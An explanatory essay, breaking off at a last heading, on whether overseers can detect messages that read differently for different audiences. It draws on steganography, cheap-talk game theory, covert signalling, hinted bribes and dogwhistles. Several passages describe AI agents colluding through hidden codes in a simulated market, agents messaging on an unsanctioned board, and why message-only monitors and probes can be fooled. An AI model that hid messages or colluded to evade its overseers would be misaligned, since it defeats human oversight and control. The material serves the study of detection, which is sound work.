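# Can an overseer detect messages written to read differently for different audiences?

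## One message, two readers: what the question means

A message can mean one thing to its intended reader and another to everyone else who reads it. Spies and people offering bribes have long relied on this, and researchers now study it among AI agents, which are programs, usually built on large language models, that talk, trade and act with little human direction. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives an example in which two sellers in a simulated market privately agree that a remark beginning with S means "hold your ask" (keep your asking price where it is) and one beginning with L means lower it. If one of them then posts "Supply looks steady this hour," its partner reads an instruction to hold its asking price, while the other sellers read only a dull comment on trading conditions.

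The sender is the seller who writes the remark, and the partner is the seller who knows how to read it. The overseer, also called the "warden", "auditor" or "monitor" in papers, watches the exchange and may object, punish or step in. An outsider is a listener who is as able as the partner but does not know about the agreement. The agreement is a convention, a shared rule that links some feature of a message to a meaning.

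AI agents increasingly work in teams, and an overseer looking for trouble checks their messages first. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluation group. The hidden part of a message can do damage even if it is short. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that agents with shared conventions can use a single bit, one yes or no, to convey whichever fact does the most harm.

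### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons gave the problem its standard form in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter before passing it on. If the warden finds anything in cipher, both prisoners go into solitary confinement, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look harmless. The warden allows the letters because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery. The prisoners expect this and will write only if they can check that a letter is genuine. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* adds the usual assumption in cryptography that the warden knows the general method and lacks only the prisoners' secret key.

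The jail represented a problem in arms control. According to Anderson, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor would report, for example, how many missiles a site held without revealing their locations. The host country wanted to read everything the sensor sent, and the sensor's owner wanted proof that nobody had forged the readings.

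Simmons noticed that the proof of authenticity could itself carry a second message. In the simplest version, each permitted reading has two valid encrypted forms. The host decrypts either form to the same correct text and rightly finds nothing improper in it, while the partner learns a yes or a no from which form arrived. This is a covert channel, a way of passing information through something with a different stated purpose. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, reports that under reasonable conditions, detecting such a channel can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

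The market's overseer is in much the same position as the warden, but the sellers' code is far cruder than Simmons's. It needs no cipher, only an agreement about a letter, and anyone who learns of the agreement can read every instruction.

### Secret, undetectable, deniable

People use "secret messages" loosely to cover three ways an overseer can fail. One is secrecy, where the overseer can't tell what was said. An encrypted email is secret, but anybody can see that it is encrypted, and that alone may incriminate the sender. In Anderson's example, a soldier exchanges enciphered messages with a hostile government, and investigators hardly need to know the contents.

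A message is undetectable if the overseer can't tell that there is anything to find. Hiding the existence of a message inside ordinary-looking content is called steganography. *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, likewise distinguishes this from cryptography, which hides a message's content but not its existence. The paper's formal definition compares suspect messages with the innocent ones the same channel would carry.

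Deniability is different, because the overseer may be nearly certain what the speaker meant. *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability* (Peet, 2024) gives the example of a driver stopped for speeding who mentions to the police officer that he has plenty of cash and asks whether they could settle this right now. The officer understands that this is a bribe offer, but when challenged, the driver replies that he only wanted to pay the fine on the spot. In an experiment Peet cites, most people who read a similar dialogue put the chance that the speaker was offering a bribe at 99%.

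Peet argues that even a 99% probability can fall short of knowledge, and he uses a standard puzzle to show it. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only ten of them bought tickets. The chance that any one spectator got in without paying is 99%, yet most of us would refuse to convict him on that figure, since he could easily be one of the ten. The driver is protected in the same way, because a few people really are naive enough to think that drivers pay fines at the roadside, and the officer cannot rule out that this driver is one of them.

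Deniability therefore depends on what the overseer wants to do. On Peet's account, a strong suspicion justifies plenty of precautions but not blame. An overseer deciding only whether to watch two agents more closely can act on much weaker evidence than one who has to prove an offence.

In practice, a message can also have some of these three properties without the others. The bribe is deniable, but the officer understands what it means. The encrypted email is secret but has neither of the other two properties. The seller's remark about supply has all three at first. If the overseer learns about the letter S, it loses the first two, but any single remark may well remain deniable, because many innocent sentences begin with S.

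### Wording codes and meaning codes

What an overseer can do about a code depends on where in the message it sits. A wording code depends on how something is said, so a paraphrase can destroy it. The sellers' code is a wording code, because the paraphrase "There is no change in supply this hour" keeps the original's meaning but begins with the wrong letter. Anderson describes an older case from the Second World War, when censors at the US post office sometimes rephrased telegrams. After one of them changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient asked, "is father dead or deceased?" A grieving relative would be unlikely to ask that, which suggests that the exact word mattered to the recipient.

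A meaning code carries its information in what a message says, so it survives an honest paraphrase. In 1942, Velvalee Dickinson, who owned a doll shop in New York, wrote letters about dolls to an address in Buenos Aires. One described leaving three "Old English dolls" at a doll hospital for repair. According to the FBI's *Velvalee Dickinson Doll Woman*, a history of the case, the Bureau's cryptographers took the dolls to be three warships and the hospital a shipyard, and Dickinson later admitted that the names of the dolls stood for types of ship. A censor could have reworded the whole letter, and the information would still have got through as long as the letter mentioned three dolls under repair.

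Surviving paraphrase did not make Dickinson's code undetectable. Wartime censors passed the letter to the FBI because its contents struck them as odd.

### What an overseer can look at

An overseer might have four kinds of evidence, and a claim that some code can or cannot be detected means little unless we know which of them the overseer is assumed to have.

- The messages. These are the easiest to collect and often the least use. To call a message suspicious, an overseer needs some idea of the reference distribution: how often each message would occur if nobody were hiding anything. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that for the reasoning that language models write out, building one is circular. To assemble a sample of innocent text, the overseer must already be able to tell which texts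 are innocent.
- The sender's private information, meaning whatever the sender knew and might have wanted to pass on. With this in hand an overseer can check whether some harmless-looking feature of the messages keeps step with it. The FBI did this with the dolls. One letter mentioned a doll in Seattle for repairs, and naval authorities confirmed that a ship damaged at Pearl Harbor had been in the Puget Sound Navy Yard when Dickinson wrote it.
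- What listeners do. A hidden instruction is worth sending only if the partner eventually acts on it. Anwar and colleagues therefore compare the partner with an outsider, whom they call the Sentinel, and ask whether the same message helps the partner more. The comparison requires that the overseer can show the message to both and that the effect appears soon enough to measure.
- The agents' internal activity. A language model computes long lists of numbers, its activations, as it reads and writes, and researchers can train a small classifier (a "probe") to look for signs of collusion in them. No warden ever had this kind of access to a prisoner. Schroeder de Witt cautions that it helps only as far as the overseer can interpret what is inside, and that deliberate obfuscation can defeat it.

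In a passive audit, the overseer reads messages and actions, changes nothing, and does not know what the sender knew. The telegram censor intervened by altering a word and waiting for the reply, which gave the censor evidence that reading alone would not have produced.

### Cheap talk and equilibrium

Nothing in the market forces a seller's remark to be true or useful. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". It may seem odd that anyone should listen to it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain why people do with a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco does not, and thinks the two equally likely. Each outcome has a payoff for each side:

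| | Rayco gives her the demanding job | Rayco gives her the undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally has high ability | Sally 2, Rayco 1 | Sally 0, Rayco 0 |
| Sally has low ability | Sally 0, Rayco 0 | Sally 1, Rayco 3 |

Suppose Sally tells the truth and Rayco believes her. Lying would get Sally 0 instead of 2 if her ability is high, and 0 instead of 1 if it is low. Rayco would do worse by ignoring her. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, so this pair of behaviours is an equilibrium.

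Farrell and Rabin point out that Sally could just as well say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided Rayco understands. In another equilibrium, Sally babbles and Rayco ignores her. Rayco then always offers the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average (half of 3), against 0.5 for the demanding one (half of 1). Rayco would average 2 if Sally's message revealed her ability and Rayco acted on it, but neither can bring about that outcome alone.

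If one payoff changes so that a low-ability Sally also gets 2 from the demanding job, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, Rayco will stop believing her, and her claim will convey nothing. A convention can last only if the sender and partner have some interests in common. Denamganaï's two sellers do, because their instructions tie each one's bonus to their combined profit. An overseer who knows the payoffs may learn from them that two agents have a reason to share a code, but not whether the code is "swordfish", a first letter or a doll.

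### Scoring a detector

Many detectors give each conversation a suspicion score, and researchers often measure their quality with the AUC, short for "area under the curve" and also written AUROC. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random guilty case above a random innocent one. Say two guilty conversations score 9 and 4, and three innocent ones score 6, 3 and 2. The guilty conversation scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1, while random guessing gets 0.5. Denamganaï shows that if coded messages turn up exactly as often as they would have innocently, every detector that reads only the messages gets 0.5.

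A detector with a good AUC still needs an alarm threshold, which determines how many innocent conversations the overseer flags (false positives). False positives matter most when guilty conversations are rare. If there are 1,000 innocent conversations and 10 guilty ones, a detector that catches 9 of the guilty and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent raises 59 alarms, 50 of them false.

Real monitors can do much worse. In Denamganaï's experiment, a language model read every seller's messages and judged whether each market contained collusion. It flagged 9 of the 10 markets where nobody had set up collusion. The sellers in those markets had been openly discussing price floors. Denamganaï counts the flags as errors, which is fair because the monitor's job was to tell the rigged markets from the rest, but a competition regulator reading the same messages might have been less sure that the flags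 were wrong.

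## When it pays to speak to two audiences at once

Sally, the job applicant in Farrell and Rabin's example, had only one listener to convince. A second listener who hears the same claim and acts on it can make a speaker either more honest or less honest. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) work out when each happens, using a model with two possible facts, two listeners, and two choices for each listener.

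### One announcement, two listeners

Suppose a smuggler's boat will land on either the north beach or the south beach, and only the smuggler knows which. A buyer and the coastguard must each pick a beach to wait on, and both want to be where the boat is. The smuggler makes one radio announcement, which both hear and understand.

The smuggler lands either in the north (state 1) or in the south (state 2). If the buyer goes to the right beach, the smuggler gains v1 in state 1 and v2 in state 2. If the coastguard goes to the right beach, the smuggler gets w1 in state 1 and w2 in state 2, and these may well be negative. A listener who goes to the wrong beach adds zero. The smuggler's payoff is the sum of the amounts from the two listeners.

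Honest talk can last only if the smuggler has no reason to lie to listeners who believe the announcement. When the boat lands in the north, telling the truth sends both listeners north and earns the smuggler v1 + w1, while lying sends both south and earns 0. So the smuggler will tell the truth if v1 + w1 ≥ 0. For a southern landing, the condition is v2 + w2 ≥ 0. If either sum is negative, the smuggler would lie about that landing, and listeners who know the payoffs have no reason to trust the radio.

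In a private talk with the buyer, the coastguard's terms drop out, so honesty requires only that v1 and v2 are each at least zero. A private talk with the coastguard requires the same of w1 and w2. A speaker who would be honest with each listener alone will therefore be honest with both together, because two numbers that are not negative cannot have a negative sum. The reverse does not hold, since a large positive number can outweigh a small negative one. Farrell and Gibbons distinguish five cases, shown here with an example of each:

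| Case | v1, v2 | w1, w2 | Honest with first listener alone? | Honest with second alone? | Public sums | Honest in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | 4, 4 | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | Yes | No | 2, 2 | Yes |
| Subversion | 3, 3 | −4, −4 | Yes | No | −1, −1 | No |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | No | No | 2, 2 | Yes |
| No communication | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | No | No | −2, −2 | No |

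Say a sale is worth 3 to the smuggler and the coastguard can only impose a fine of 1. The coastguard has no good reason to believe a private tip from the smuggler. On the open radio, the smuggler earns 3 − 1 = 2 by telling the truth and nothing by lying, so he tells the truth and the coastguard learns where the boat is. This is one-sided discipline, because the buyer's presence keeps the smuggler honest with the coastguard.

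If the fine rises to 4, the truth earns −1 and a lie still earns 0. The smuggler can no longer be believed in public, although the buyer would have trusted the same words in private. This loss of credibility in public is called subversion. Farrell and Gibbons mention letters of recommendation, whose writers may be less honest if the subject will read them, and summit meetings, where public statements could easily turn negotiation into posturing. Subversion doesn't arise in every setting with several listeners. In *Going Public* (2026), which models a principal trying to influence a collective decision, public messages can bring about every outcome that private ones can.

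An example of mutual discipline is a firm that knows whether its profits are high (state 1) or low (state 2). In either state, it wants the agency that rates its bonds to think profits are high, and the union to think they are low and ask for modest wages. Neither would believe the firm in private. But if the firm has to tell both of them the same thing, claiming high profits to win over the agency also raises the union's demands. With v = (3, −1) for the agency and w = (−1, 3) for the union, the firm gets 2 for telling the truth in either state and 0 for lying, so both can believe what it says.

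Opposite temptations can also cancel out when there are more than two possible facts. In *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2008) consider a sender who knows a number from 0 to 1 and two listeners who each pick a number in response. The sender wants both to pick the true number, while each listener wants to miss it by a fixed amount, called a bias. If the sender cares equally about the two, public talk works as though there were a single listener with the average of their biases. If one listener wants to be 0.3 too high and the other 0.3 too low, the average is zero and the sender can reveal everything. The listeners' squared errors add up to 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if the sender tells the truth, and 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20 if the sender exaggerates by 0.1. Goltsman and Pavlov also find that a sender who mixes public and private messages can often convey more than one who uses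 only one kind. The public statement commits the sender to one story, and the private messages add different details for each listener.

A speaker who could be honest in public may still prefer to say nothing. Listeners who are told nothing still have to act, and the speaker may prefer what they do. Suppose that when they have to guess, the agency gives a high rating and the union asks for modest wages. The firm then gets 3 in either state, compared with 2 for telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who knows which of two employees will be promoted and keeps it secret so that neither leaves. Silence helps only when the listeners would guess different states. If both would guess the same state, an honest speaker can always produce the same actions by naming that state. The speaker therefore loses nothing by being honest, and Farrell and Gibbons expect the speaker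 to tell the truth.

### A test with students

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) ran the first laboratory test of the model, with 48 Princeton students in four sessions. In each round a computer tossed a coin and showed the result to the sender, who then sent the message "heads" or "tails". Each listener then chose between two actions. The coin toss and the listeners' choices determined how many points everyone earned, and the students later exchanged their points for cash. They played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 in groups of three, where the sender had to send both listeners the same message. The computer reshuffled groups and roles every round.

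Each three-person game combined two of the two-person games, so Battaglini and Makarov could measure the effect of adding a second listener. In theory, when honest talk is possible, senders should always tell the truth and listeners should always act on it; otherwise, messages should match the coin half the time and listeners should follow them half the time.

| Game | Truth told to first listener alone | Truth told to second alone | Truth told to both | First listener follows public message | Second listener follows public message |
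|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% | 72% | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| No communication | 72% | 63% | 56% | 55% | 70% |

The students acting as senders behaved much as the model predicts. The most striking result came under mutual discipline, where they told the truth 43% or 63% of the time to a single listener but 94% of the time to both together. Battaglini and Makarov made ten comparisons, each between a two-person game and the three-person game built from it. Senders' honesty rose, fell or stayed level as expected in all ten, and listeners' trust did so in eight.

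The biggest failure came from students playing the second listener in the one-sided discipline game. They followed the message only 17% of the time, though it was true 92% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that they focused on their own conflict with the sender and forgot about the other listener, who was keeping the sender honest. That would explain why they ignored the message, but it doesn't quite explain why they mostly did the opposite of what it implied.

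The results of the subversion game are also odd. Senders told the truth 80% of the time, though under the model they had no reason to do so more than half the time. The first listener, whose interests matched the sender's, followed only 22% of the messages, while the sender's opponent followed 69%. So the messages revealed a good deal of information, and the opponent used most of it. Listeners made fewer mistakes as the rounds went on, and they improved fastest in the games where their own relationship with the sender gave a misleading picture of the whole game.

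This was a small experiment at one university, and a later one gave weaker support. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, by Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues, has the same title as the original paper. This later experiment also found that speaking in public disciplines senders, but much less than the theory implies.

### Signals that only some listeners catch

In all of these games, both listeners understand the words in the same way. When the smuggler says "north", the coastguard learns exactly what the buyer learns. The model can therefore explain why a speaker would want to inform one listener and not the other, but it cannot represent a message that does so.

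In *The evolution of covert signaling* (2018), Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath describe covert signals, which the intended listeners understand and others miss. People use them to show what sort of person they are, so that they can find others like themselves without antagonising everybody else. For example, on the day after the 2016 US presidential election, some Twitter users posted remarks containing the phrase "remember that scene". Readers had to know both the film being referenced and the politics to recognise a comment on the result. Smaldino (2024) explains in *Signaling* that people need shared context as well as the words to build the meaning of such a remark. Political dogwhistles work in a similar way.

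The payoffs are easiest to follow in a simplified version by van der Does, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks*. A signaller faces an audience of n people, and a fraction d of them are unlike the signaller. Everyone similar who catches the signal likes it, which is worth b. Everyone unlike who catches it dislikes it, which costs c. Any listener catches an open signal with probability R. With a covert signal, similar listeners catch it with a lower probability, rI, and unlike listeners with a lower one still, rO. Leaving out a fixed payment that is the same in both cases, the expected payoffs are:

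- Open signal: R(1 − d)nb − R·dnc
- Covert signal: rI(1 − d)nb − rO·dnc

Subtracting one from the other shows that covert signalling is better when

(R − rO)·d·c > (R − rI)·(1 − d)·b

The left side is the dislike the signaller avoids by being subtle, and the right side is the liking the signaller gives up because some friends miss the hidden meaning too.

Van der Does and colleagues estimated the probabilities from an experiment as R = 0.8, rI = 0.6 and rO = 0.5. If a like and a dislike both count for 1, covert signalling is the better choice once more than 40% of the audience is unlike the signaller. If a dislike counts for only half as much, the threshold rises to about 57%. Earlier versions of the theory assumed that unlike listeners never catch a covert signal (rO = 0), which lowers the first threshold to 20%. Covert signalling is therefore useful in far fewer situations if unlike listeners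 sometimes catch the signal.

The fraction d depends on how freely people can choose their company. Someone who can choose to deal only with friends has a small d and might as well signal openly, because an open signal helps friends find each other and puts off only people who would never have become partners. Someone who has to live or work alongside people unlike them can't avoid those people's dislike. Smaldino and Turner (2020) argue in *Covert signaling is an adaptive communication strategy in diverse populations* that covert signals do best when being discovered is very harmful and people have limited freedom to pick their partners. They also expect covert signals to be more common among "invisible" minorities, who seldom meet someone similar by chance.

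### Choosing tweets for a hostile audience

Van der Does and colleagues tested the idea in the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. They collected tweets from politically engaged users and asked 1,992 people of known political leanings to rate samples of them. Strong partisans on the same side as the tweet's author recognised the politics of some tweets that moderates rated as neutral, and the researchers looked for covert tweets among these. Then 481 participants each saw 40 tweets from their own side, about half of them covert, and chose which to share with an audience of ten. A participant earned one cent for each audience member who liked most of the shared tweets, and lost half a cent or a full cent for each one who disliked most of them.

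As the number of political opponents in the audience rose from one to nine, participants shared about 5.4 fewer tweets. For a given number shared, they included about 0.7 more covert tweets. This was the main effect the model implied, and participants who adapted in this way earned larger bonuses. But when the listeners who differed from the participant were more moderate or more radical members of the same party, their number made no difference.

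Doubling the cost of a dislike had no significant effect either. This null result is weak evidence against the model, because the model's payoffs implied only a small effect and the most anyone could lose by it was 20 cents.

The drop in the total number of tweets points to a gap in the model. With nine opponents in the audience and a penalty of a full cent for each dislike, open signalling loses an expected 6.4 cents and covert signalling loses 3.9, but a participant who shared nothing would have lost nothing. Van der Does and colleagues suggest that later versions of the theory should include the decision whether to signal at all.

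The experiment is better evidence about how people adapt to an audience than about secrecy. Participants chose from tweets that other people had written, and the researchers could not tell whether the participants meant to send a hidden signal or only wanted to avoid dislikes. The tweets were also not very well hidden, since an rO of 0.5 means that about half of the opponents reacted badly to them.

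### How long a hidden channel lasts

A hidden channel works only if the receiver has reason to believe the messages sent through it. Suppose the smuggler facing a fine of 4 agrees on a code with the buyer, and the coastguard hears only small talk. The fine then no longer affects what the smuggler tells the buyer, as in a private conversation, and the buyer can trust the message because v1 and v2 are both positive. Assume that the two landings are equally likely and that a listener who knows nothing goes north. Without the code, the smuggler gets 3 − 4 = −1 from a northern landing and nothing from a southern one, for an average of −0.5. With the code, a southern landing earns 3, and the average rises to 1. If the fine is only 1, honest use of the open radio already earns 2 and the code raises that to 2.5, so the smuggler has much less to gain from inventing one.

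In the example of the rating agency and the union, the firm would gain nothing from a code that only the agency could read, because the agency would trust a coded boast no more than a private one. So a hidden channel can last only if the sender wants the partner to act correctly in both states, and it is worth having only if it would hurt the sender for the overseer to understand the messages.

The payoffs for covert signalling also account for the possibility that the code leaks. Suppose there is an audience of ten, five of them hostile, with the same probabilities as before and a like worth 1. Staying silent has a payoff of 0.

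| Cost of a dislike | Open signal | Covert signal that half of the hostile listeners catch | Covert signal that none of them catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | −2 | 3 |

If the overseer catches some coded messages, the sender does best to speak openly when the penalty is low, use code when it is moderate, and stay silent when it is high. If the overseer never catches them, the penalty has no effect on coded talk. An overseer who can punish messages, but can't veto what the sender and partner go on to do, may therefore push them into code by raising the penalty. Heavier penalties stop coded talk only if the overseer catches enough of it.

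These figures are based on a fixed chance of a leak, but hostile listeners have good reason to learn the code. "Let's go Brandon" started as a covert insult to Joe Biden, and van der Does and colleagues cite it as a signal that became open as more people learned it. Dunivin and Smaldino (2024), in *Dynamics of covert signaling*, model this process with groups that learn each other's signals. They find three outcomes, depending on how likely detection is and how much it harms the sender. Signals may settle into stable conventions that never die out, or informative signals may never emerge. Between these extremes, new signals keep replacing the ones that the other group has learned. A list of known codes then soon goes out of date, because senders drop a code once the overseer can read it.

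## Veiled bribes and dogwhistles: meanings a speaker can deny

A driver who suggests settling a speeding ticket on the spot doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt and will take the money, or honest and may arrest him for offering it. In *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), Pinker, Nowak and Lee work out when a hint like this is his best choice. Unlike a covert signaller, who hopes that hostile listeners will miss the signal, the driver can assume that both kinds of officer understand him. He relies on the honest one being unable to do much about it.

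### When a hint beats silence

Suppose a ticket costs $100, a bribe $50 and an arrest for bribery $500. The driver's costs are then:

| | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average, if half of officers are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Offer a bribe openly | $50 | $500 | $275 |
| Hint at a bribe | $50 | $100 | $75 |

If a fraction q of officers are honest, an open offer costs 50 + 450q on average and a hint costs 50 + 50q. The open offer is better than silence only when fewer than one officer in nine is honest. The hint is better than both whenever some officers are honest and others are not.

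The table assumes that corrupt officers always act on a hint and honest ones never do. Now let a corrupt officer act on it with probability a, and an honest one with probability b. The average cost of hinting becomes

(1 − q)[50a + 100(1 − a)] + q[500b + 100(1 − b)]

When half of officers are honest, this comes to 100 − 25a + 200b, so a hint is better than silence only if a is more than eight times b. For example, if corrupt officers accept 80% of hints, a hint is better only if honest officers make arrests after fewer than 10% of the hints they hear. If a and b were equal for every possible wording, a hint would never be the best choice, and the driver should either say nothing or make the offer as plainly as he can, depending on how many officers are honest.

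The hint works because a corrupt officer needs less proof than an honest one. In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker (2010) give the example of a corrupt officer who takes the money once he is 80% sure that it is a bribe, and an honest one who makes an arrest only at 99%. The driver should choose words that leave both officers between 80% and 99% sure. The honest officer is cautious because some innocent drivers make the same remark and a failed arrest could bring a lawsuit. If a failed arrest is 99 times as bad for him as a successful one is good, he should wait until he is 99% sure.

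A milder response, which would need less proof, would be to let honest officers add a surcharge to the ticket of anyone who hinted. If half of officers were honest, any surcharge above $50 would make silence cheaper for the driver than hinting. But naive drivers who only wanted to pay their fine would have to pay the surcharge too.

Lee and Pinker tested the model on Harvard undergraduates, who imagined driving through a fictitious former Soviet republic. An officer stopped them in each of eight counties, and they were told how many of the county's officers were honest and what a bribe, a ticket and an arrest would cost. They then divided 100 points among four things to say, ranging from "I've really learned my lesson" to an open offer of money. The students preferred vaguer wording when more of the officers were honest. They were more direct when the ticket cost nine times as much as the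 bribe than when it cost twice as much. This makes sense because, at the higher ticket price of $450, an open offer beats silence until eight officers in nine are honest.

The students also expected corrupt officers to act on hints more readily than honest officers would, as the model requires. But the analysis used only 23 people's answers, and they reported what they imagined officers would do, which is no evidence about real officers.

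In counties with no honest officers, an open offer is the best choice under the model, yet many students stayed fairly vague. Lee and Pinker suspect that a blunt offer is embarrassing even when it is safe. Pinker and colleagues give another explanation, using the example of Harry inviting Sally up to see his etchings. She declines, and both know what he was asking. But Sally can still wonder whether Harry thinks she is naive, and Harry can wonder whether Sally thinks he is obtuse, so they can stay friends. If he had asked outright, his request would have become common knowledge, meaning that each would know that the other knew, that the other knew they knew, and so on. On this view, a denial can be implausible as long as it is possible.

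### What a denial changes

Philosophers disagree about how a denial protects a speaker. Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou hold that a speaker has deniability if, after she denies meaning something, her listener does not know whether she meant it. In a more general version of their account, she has deniability if the listener would no longer be justified in treating that meaning as a reason for a particular response.

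In *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, Berstler applies this to an estate agent, Barbara, who suggests to a Black couple that they might be more comfortable in a "transitional" neighbourhood. Dan, one of the couple, asks whether that is because they are Black, and Barbara denies it. Dan finds her denial outrageously implausible, but on Dinges and Zakkou's account he may still not know what she meant, and without that knowledge he can't properly lodge a discrimination complaint.

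Peet objects that the denial in the bribe case gives the officer no new evidence, because the officer expects the driver to deny offering a bribe whether the driver is corrupt or merely naive. If 99 out of every 100 drivers who use those words are offering a bribe, and all 100 would deny it if challenged, the chance that this driver is guilty is still 99% after he denies it. So if the officer doesn't know after the denial that it was a bribe, he didn't know before it either.

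Peet also describes a man who drops a skilful hint but is such a nervous liar that his denial would give him away. Dinges and Zakkou's definition seems to imply that he never had deniability. Peet thinks he had it and would lose it by trying to deny the hint, which seems closer to how people ordinarily use the word.

Dinges and Zakkou make so much depend on the denial because speakers can deny much of what they say, and if listeners never knew the meaning of anything deniable, they would seldom learn from what others told them. Peet replies that this argument relies on the controversial assumption that people can learn from a remark only if they know what the speaker said.

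The dispute matters to an overseer deciding whether to ask suspects what they meant. If Peet is right, the overseer loses nothing by asking, because a routine denial is no evidence either way and a bad one may confirm the suspicion.

### When knowing is not enough

Berstler argues that a speaker can have deniability even when everyone knows what she meant. Her simplest example is *Bronston v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1973. At a bankruptcy hearing, a creditor's lawyer had asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. That was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had one himself. American perjury law more or less permits such false implications if the words themselves are true, so better evidence of what Bronston meant would not have helped to prove perjury.

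Informal rules can protect people in the same way. In one example, Lucy glares at her rival Michael in a faculty meeting and says that "nobody would ever dream of violating the confidentiality of these proceedings". Everyone there knows she is accusing him of doing so. But the department follows what Berstler calls a two-tracking norm, under which colleagues can hint at things as nastily as they like as long as their open remarks are polite. If Michael openly says the accusation hurt him, he is the one who breaks the rule.

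The secrecy around an open secret usually protects the people involved, but it can also protect someone who hints at it. In one example, everyone in an office knows that Mark and Coraline are having an affair, but nobody may mention it or admit that others know. Mark asks a meeting how the staff could get on better, and Alejandro mutters, "I think this office needs fewer extracurricular activities, not more." Mark can't even call the joke unprofessional, because to take it as a joke about him he has to assume that everyone knows about the affair.

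Dinges and Zakkou would say that in many such cases the speaker is merely untouchable, meaning that it would be foolish to challenge her. Lucy might control a grant that Michael needs, for example. Berstler answers that such power would protect Lucy however she phrased the insult, while a two-tracking norm protects her only if she hints. The distinction seems fair, though Berstler argues from plausible descriptions of social rules and does not measure how often people follow them. In MIT's *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, published in 2026, she compares two-tracking to a Cold War proxy battle, which lets both sides attack each other without starting something worse. She advises the targets of such remarks to reply with clever hints of their own.

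An overseer in Michael's position has all the evidence he needs, but he would have to change the rule about which remarks count in order to respond openly.

### Dogwhistles

A hinted bribe usually has one listener, while a dogwhistle is a remark to a mixed audience that sounds ordinary to most of them and has an additional effect on the rest. The term entered American politics through opinion polling. In 1988 a *Washington Post* journalist used it to describe small changes in a question's wording that produced very different answers because respondents heard something the researchers did not.

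In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, Saul (2018) sorts dogwhistles by whether the target audience notices them and whether the speaker intends them. In an explicit dogwhistle, the target audience consciously recognises a coded message. For example, when George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people in his 2003 State of the Union address, most listeners heard a pleasant cliché, but many evangelical Christians recognised a favourite phrase for the power of Christ.

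An implicit dogwhistle influences people who don't notice it. Saul's main example is a 1988 campaign advert that attacked Michael Dukakis, the Democratic candidate for president, over a scheme that gave prisoners temporary leave. It described how Willie Horton raped a woman and stabbed a man while on leave. The advert never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who is Black. Many white voters who resented Black Americans also thought of themselves as believers in equality, and would have rejected an openly racist message. The advert could appeal to their resentment without their realising it.

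People can also use a dogwhistle without meaning to. In one survey that Saul describes, researchers asked some people about building prisons for "violent criminals" and others about "violent inner city criminals". She reports that the phrase "inner city" works much as the Horton advert did. Quaranto, in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, points out that the assistants who read out such questions may not know what the study is about, so the words can have their effect without the speaker intending it.

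Quaranto argues that two practices exist for using the same words. All competent speakers know one of them, only some know the other, and both fit the same conversations. A speaker may set off the second practice without having heard of it. This makes guilt harder for an overseer to judge, because a coded effect on the audience does not show that the speaker intended it. Such codes also aren't always sinister. Gay speakers, for example, used "friend of Dorothy" to identify themselves safely to others who knew the phrase.

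### Where the second meaning comes from

If the hidden message were part of what the words mean, it would be hard to deny. Someone who uses an ethnic slur can't credibly claim to have nothing against the group. But a person can know what "welfare" means without knowing that some politicians use it to evoke stereotypes about Black Americans. McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, uses this contrast to argue against the philosopher Jason Stanley, who treats the hidden message as part of the expression's conventional meaning.

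The philosopher Justin Khoo suggests that listeners infer the second message. In 2014 the congressman Paul Ryan spoke of men "in our inner cities" who were not working. A listener who believes that inner-city neighbourhoods are mostly Black will conclude that Ryan was talking about Black men. Ryan can deny having said this because the conclusion depends on a premise the listener supplied.

Khoo's account explains deniability, but it implies that any phrase that refers to the same thing should work equally well. McCready objects that "downtown neighborhoods" does not have the same effect as "inner city", nor "assistance to the poor" the same effect as "welfare". If Khoo were right, dogwhistles would be meaning codes and would still work after an honest paraphrase. McCready's examples suggest that many of them are wording codes, which would explain why a speaker can deny the message but has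 to choose the words carefully.

### A game of personas

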